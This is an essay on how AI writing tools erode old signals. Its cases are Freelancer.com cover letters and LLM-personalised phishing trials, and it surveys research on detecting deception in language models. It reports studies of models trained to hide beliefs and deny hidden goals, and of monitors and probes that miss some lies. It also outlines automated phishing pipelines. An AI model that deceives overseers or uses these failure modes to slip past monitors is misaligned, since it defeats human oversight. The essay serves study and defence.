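In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it. In Galdin and Silbert's data from late March 2024 onwards, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

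A score one standard deviation higher was now worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted whether a job would receive a five-star rating. The later sample of 1,659 hired workers is small, but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

The time workers spent on a proposal still predicted good work. Doubling that time was associated with an increase in the chance of a five-star job of about 3.5 percentage points before ChatGPT and 3.2 points afterwards. Careful and careless workers still differed, but the text had largely stopped reflecting the difference. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores also varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike.

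This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things also changed. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed which coding jobs people wanted to outsource. Still, the timing points to the writing tools. Before ChatGPT, applicants who scored three points higher were 30% to 40% more likely to get the job. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its own tool.

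Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the tool's introduction more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They compared how letters changed among workers who got the tool and among those who didn't, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the tool's introduction, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effect had levelled off within a month.

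The measure of tailoring was how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Access also seemed to increase callbacks, in which an employer starts a private chat with an applicant, by about 5%. The callback result is fragile, because it disappears if callback rates in the two groups would have diverged even slightly without the tool.

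Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and its link to job offers disappeared. These two results have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of the tool's effect than the change in the letters.

The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers may have recognised some of the machine-written letters, as frequent chatbot users often can. But they also gave less credit for tailoring to workers who hadn't used the tool, some of whom presumably still tailored their letters by hand. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring by 51%, and newcomers by 29%.

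Even before the tool, tailoring was a weak signal, accounting for less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. Making a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of selection from about 0.6% to 0.7%, a small but useful advantage among 50 applicants.

Some effort may still be visible in letters drafted with the tool. Workers sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. Employers might have responded to the editing, or workers might have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best. An experiment that randomly assigned editing time could separate these explanations.

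### Who gained and who lost

The tool increased tailoring most for workers who used to send generic letters. The gain was about half the usual size for those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average.

People who write in a second language may gain more from writing software in markets where employers mark down poor English. Cui and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton of software that mainly corrected jobseekers' spelling and grammar. The software improved their chances of finding work, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. If the mistakes had been a reliable sign of poor work, satisfaction should have fallen. Employers had apparently been rejecting some capable people for their spelling.

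Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, or in the share of jobs filled or completed, in the five months after the tool's launch. Any harm therefore probably came from employers choosing different people, which is harder to observe.

Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures on this come from a simulation. In it, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, partly because more able workers tend to have higher costs and can't match the lowest prices.

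The simulation uses only data from before ChatGPT and assumes employers learn nothing from written proposals, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Galdin and Silbert also don't measure ability directly. They infer it from workers' effort and prices, assuming that effort is easier for abler workers. In their model, everything else an employer can see about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability, so removing the proposals has a large effect. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size depends on these assumptions, and nobody has observed it.

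### Spelling mistakes as a warning of fraud

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords, money or access to a computer. Liverpool John Moores University tells its staff and students that poor grammar and spelling can be a sign of phishing, and many organisations give similar advice. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Tips to help you identify the most common phishing attacks* links the mistakes to scams from overseas. Elsewhere, the Centre adds that legitimate organisations usually proofread.

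Both reasons rely on mistakes as cues to who wrote the message. Such mistakes are only indirect cues to fraud, because a genuine supplier in another country may make the same ones as a fraudster there.

The errors in scam emails may not be involuntary. Guardio, a security company, describes an argument by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers make obvious errors deliberately, so that careful readers delete the email and the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay. If so, the errors are a signal, and a scammer with a language model might keep them. But this argument about incentives doesn't establish how many scammers think this way.

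People say they look for mistakes. In *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people reading email in virtual reality headsets, one participant called typos "a big red flag" and another doubted that hackers have good grammar. It is much less clear that this protects anyone. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers deliberately put spelling errors and other clues into phishing emails, and many people at the university clicked anyway. The researchers suspected that the clues were not decisive for many readers, but every email contained clues, so they couldn't tell how many people the clues had stopped from clicking.

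Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails asking for payment are fraudulent, and that half of the fraudulent emails and a tenth of the honest ones contain language mistakes. A mistake then raises the chance of fraud from 10% to about 36%. That justifies a phone call, even though 90 of the 140 emails with mistakes are honest. Now suppose the fraudsters start using language models, and only 5% of their emails contain mistakes. A mistake then lowers the chance of fraud to about 5%. A reader who kept following the old advice to treat mistakes as a warning sign would suspect 90 honest senders, many of them writing in a second language, and only 5 fraudulent ones.

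### Clicks on machine-written phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people who were recruited mostly around universities and expected targeted marketing. One language model searched the web and compiled a profile of each target, and another used the profile to write a personalized email.

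| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control (ordinary spam) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Language model | 54% |
| Language model with human help | 56% |

The control email began as real spam, which the researchers toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it. The gap between 12% and 54% is therefore between a relevant, carefully designed email and a weak one, and machine fluency may explain little of it. With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher rates has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, which is too wide to establish that the model equalled the experts. The experts also had a harder task, since they wrote one email for their whole group. The 2026 journal article by Heiding and colleagues reports the same trial with the same click rates, so it isn't a second test.

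Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Using only each person's email address, their software searched the web, and openly available language models turned the results into a profile and an email. Of the people who received generic emails, 3.9% clicked, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by the models and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans.

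The model's personalised emails beat the generic ones by a similar margin whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so machine phrasing alone seems to have made little difference. Personal detail mattered much more, and people used it better than these models. But the trial did not compare clean emails with error-filled ones, so it can't show how much protection readers lost when spelling mistakes became rarer.

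The paper puts the advantage at 2.74 times the generic click rate, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, from the lead researchers' institute, puts it at 2.4. BIFOLD expects a larger effect outside the study, because the participants had security training and knew they were in a study, and because the models were fairly simple. Better models would probably do better, but training and forewarning may have reduced clicks on every kind of email. If so, click rates would be higher elsewhere, but the ratio would be the same.

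The recipients in this trial lost much the same cue as the employers on Freelancer.com. An email that mentioned the recipient's current project used to suggest, though never prove, that the sender knew her or had taken some trouble over her. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was already warning in 2021 that criminals use personal information they find online. But a fraudster had to research each victim by hand, which limited how many he could target. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of automatic personalisation at about $0.03 per email.

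A scammer must still ask the reader to do something, and that request remains in the email whoever or whatever writes it. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none. Still, the result suggests that a reader can learn more from what an email asks them to do than from how well it is written.

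### Information its subject cannot easily change

In 2002 the communication researchers Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed warranting, the idea that people judging someone online should give more weight to information that the person can't easily manipulate. For example, a woman's claim that she is a good cook should count for less than the same claim from her dinner guests.

Walther and other colleagues tested this in 2009 with invented Facebook profiles, in which the owner's self-description sometimes conflicted with friends' comments. When readers judged physical attractiveness, the friends' comments outweighed the owner's claims, as the theory predicts. The results were less clear for how outgoing the owner was, perhaps because people think they can judge that from the way somebody writes.

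Employers on Freelancer.com behaved roughly as the theory predicts. As tailoring lost influence, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score grew by 22%. The score is built from past employers' reviews, which a worker can't rewrite with a chatbot. But the site also lists applications largely in order of this score, so employers who read less of the list would produce the same pattern. Reputation did not gain influence over final job offers, which employers often made after chatting with applicants.

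This shift is hard on newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84% of applicants had never had a job through the site, so they had no reviews there. A good programmer with weak English can now send an excellent first application, but employers no longer give much weight to one. Cui and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse for school-leavers and college applicants, who may have nothing comparable to a page of reviews.

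Email recipients can also use information that the sender didn't write. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), 64% of participants who weren't fooled by phishing emails had paid attention to the sender's address, compared with 36% of those who were. Addresses aren't always reliable, because a fraudster can easily fake the displayed name and can register an address that looks almost right.

Warnings from the mail provider are harder for the sender to control. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), a security warning cut the share of people who said they would click a phishing link by 12.3% to 37.9%. False warnings also put people off legitimate links, and the researchers feared that readers who see too many false warnings will learn to ignore real ones.

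Official advice has partly caught up. The NI Cyber Security Centre still lists poor spelling as a warning sign, but it says it is unrealistic to expect staff to spot every phishing email, and it tells businesses to know their regular partners and question suspicious requests. According to Security Blogs (2026), the NCSC's guidance on scam messages concentrates on appeals to authority, urgency, emotion, scarcity and current events. A fraudster can leave these out as easily as correct his spelling, but a victim who feels no urgency has time to check. For example, an accounts clerk who gets a faultless email announcing a regular supplier's new bank details can ring the number on last year's invoice.

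## Measuring the model instead of reading its text

Whoever runs a language model can examine much more than the messages it sends. If a hotel's booking assistant tells a guest that a closed pool is open, the guest sees only that claim. The company running the model can go back to the moment after the claim and ask the model other questions, record its internal activity, and often read the reasoning it wrote before answering.

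Internal activity never reaches the guest, so it is not leakage in the sense used so far. Measuring it is more like scanning a liar's brain than noticing a blush. But measuring it can show whether a deceptive model is in a different state from an honest one, and that difference is the first thing leakage requires.

### Asking unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internal activity. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest, and collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model normally got that question right.

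After each answer, the researchers asked the same 48 yes-or-no questions, all unrelated to it. Half mentioned lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten were factual, and 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers reset the conversation before each question so earlier questions could not affect the reply. They then used logistic regression, which gives each reply a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability that the original answer was a lie.

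When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied, it never admitted it. The unrelated questions detected its lies with an AUC above 0.99, even on topics missing from the training examples. The AUC fell to 0.76 in role-played situations that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", instead of its replies, raised this to 0.74. Some settings also needed a different threshold, and choosing one requires labelled lies from that setting.

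The detector seems to have measured a disposition to lie as much as the lie itself. Its scores closely tracked how often the model would lie in later answers. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and it could miss a lie if the model was then told to be truthful. This is mind-reading in Krebs and Dawkins's sense, since the detector predicts what the model will do next.

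### How labelled examples become a probe

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect passages in which the model is lying and passages in which it is honest, and record the numbers from one layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a very simple version, which subtracts the average honest list from the average deceptive one:

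w = average for lies − average for truths

The result, w, is a direction that points from truths towards lies. To score a new passage, the researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in w and add up the products. If the total passes a threshold, the probe classifies the passage as a lie.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for lies and (1, 2) for truths. Then w is (2, −1). The average lie scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average truth scores 0, so a natural threshold is 2.5, halfway between them. A new passage with the numbers (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as a lie. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and researchers often use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the examples.

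In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy and nutrition. The probe's task was to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the model's activity at the end of the text.

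Probes were close to chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary models with at least 7 billion. Boxo and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for larger reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but the team tested only one such model, with 7 billion parameters. The smallest models may often have had no internal representation of which answer was right, in which case a probe would have had nothing to detect.

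"Deception" is too strong a word for this task, as Boxo and colleagues acknowledge, because the models were arguing for answers they had been given. A probe could succeed by detecting that an argument was weak or unusual, whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone.

### What a probe may be measuring instead

A probe uses whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took probes from earlier research and tested them on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. The definition is debatable, since an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying, but it gives each answer a clear label.

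Most of the probes initially did well on Llama 3.3, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the true answers as more suspicious than the false ones.

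Another test suggests why. The researchers asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared its internal activity for "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with its activity for "[11]", which has the right brackets but the wrong sum. For most such pairs, all but one of the earlier probes rated the false answer as more honest, and the exception's scores were reversed in other tests. Apparently, the probes scored disobedient answers as dishonest because the honest answers in their training examples had usually been obedient too.

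Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer meant answering truthfully. The probe reached 0.98 on the characters even when both answers followed the same instruction. This is an improvement, but they designed the probe around faults they had already found, and they expect others remain.

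Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) paired the same factual sentences with instructions to be honest or dishonest. They cut each sentence off before it became clear whether it was true, so that the probe would respond to the intention to deceive rather than to the false statement. They varied the instructions to target particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and tested the probes on ten datasets using Google's Gemma 2.

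A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.69, and the best single alternative reached 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this overstates performance because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test, the probe designed for a given kind of deception beat the standard one on 12 of 16 artificial datasets. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that probes using a single direction lost 20% to 40% of the available signal and did not transfer between kinds of deception.

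The standard probe also flagged many harmless passages of fiction. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company's reputation but answered truthfully, and the probe still classified the answer as deceptive.

### Whether the model believes what it denies

To test any of these methods, researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples are hard to confirm. It compares the problem to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on a similar reflex. Instructions meant to make a model lie can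 also lead it to play a role or change what it believes.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the belief in each model's written reasoning. One had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used feminine forms, which suggests that the assumption affected more than its answers to direct questions.

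Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. Accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Accuracy, told to lie | Accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
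| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probe on the answer itself still ranked lies above truths fairly often, but its threshold no longer suited the new models. The text classifier had much the same problem when Llama rewrote people's stories. Even a perfect detector might score below 100% in this test, since some of the supposed lies may have been sincere.

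The test is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie. Their examples therefore leave out lies that no existing method can detect, which are the ones that matter most for judging whether a deceiver could escape notice.

A newer study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), got much better results on some of the same models. It trained more complex probes on about 150,000 conversations, using activity from several layers and many words at once. It tested them on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, comparing each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight.

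In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal. Only one of them had it, so only its denials were lies. A probe separated these lies from the other model's true denials almost perfectly. A reader could not have done this from the wording, because the denials had the same form. Differences between the two models might have helped the probe, but it also succeeded when it compared denials from a single model, which those differences can't explain.

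However, the probes had little advantage over a much simpler measurement. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Even when a model is more likely to deny a lie than admit it, it can give admission a higher probability than it would after an honest answer. Comparing the two probabilities gave a median AUC of 0.91 across the eight models, about the same as the probes'.

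The probes also failed in some cases. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider but to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal when talking to free users. That is plausible, but researchers need independent evidence that the model was sincere before they use sincerity to explain a missed lie. Either way, an inspector who tested the model only as a free user would have missed nearly all of its false denials.

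### What probes add to reading the transcript

A probe is worth using only if it finds something that a careful reader of the full record would miss. Avi Parrack and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by comparing text-based monitors with and without probes. According to Natarajan and colleagues, that work also confirmed that the probes often responded to features other than deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made a similar comparison with models that carried out computer tasks but also had secret instructions to do something else. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the model had done anything the user had not asked for, and measured its internal activity with the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of tasks. The best text monitors, language models that read a record of the actions, had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

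On those figures, the probes added hardly anything. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main text monitor. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors could not see the model's reasoning, and some commercial models that might have been better monitors refused many of the requests.

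*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a high AUC can mislead. Its probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979, but caught only 57% of deceptive cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the scores had followed the equal bell curves assumed earlier, the probe would have caught about 71% at the 1% threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a related problem in an influential probe from 2025. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the detection rate fell to 73% after a correction to how the threshold was set.

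*AgentDecept* used a probe on one model to detect deception by another. The researchers fed records of Google's Gemini at work into GLM-4.7-Flash and measured GLM's activity. Any sign of deception that the probe found must therefore have been in the record. This suggests that some probes pick up subtle signs in text, much like the programs that find lies in people's statements, rather than a state hidden inside the deceiver. But the record of an agent's work contains much more than the messages it sends to other people.

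### Written reasoning as a trace

Someone who can read both a reasoning model's reasoning and its reply can detect a lie without a probe. When a user asked the model in the French example whether it thought the user was male or female, its reasoning included a statement that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing. Its reply said that it had no information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and answers of their 13 trained models and judge whether those models were lying. Its accuracy was 82%, far higher than that of the detectors in the table. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, so this method had an unfair advantage.

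Written reasoning is also text the model produces, and it may leave out some of what determines the answer. Smith and colleagues consider it a sound source of labels for current models but doubt that it will always be one. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor.

### Who can take these measurements

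| Method | What it requires | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Resetting the conversation many times, and ideally seeing the probabilities of the replies | The developer, or a customer with suitable technical access |
| Probe | The model's internal activity and labelled examples | The developer, or anyone able to run an openly available model |
| Written reasoning | The full reasoning, not just a summary | The developer, and others if the developer shares it |

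A person who receives an email has none of this access. She usually doesn't know which model wrote the message, if any did, and cannot return to the conversation that produced it. A guest chatting with the booking assistant could ask it odd questions, but could not rewind the chat after each one and would have no trained classifier to interpret the replies.

People with access to the model's internals may have no reason to measure them on the reader's behalf. If a car dealer tells a model to keep quiet about a faulty gearbox, the dealer already knows about the deception. The model's developer might detect it, but would have to monitor customers' messages and decide what to do about a suspicious one. Measurement is also harder if the model only avoids the subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect false statements, not misleading silence. In *AgentDecept*, a detector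 for false statements, concealment and evasion caught 36% of cases at the threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns.

Measuring a model cannot reveal a person's intent if the model never had the relevant information. When the tenant asks for a polite message saying that he sent the rent on Monday, his request doesn't show whether he did. If an honest tenant typed the same request, the model would process it in the same way, and a probe would give both messages the same score. If the tenant mentioned in his request that he hadn't paid, a probe might respond to the false claim, but anyone able to run the probe could probably read the request too.
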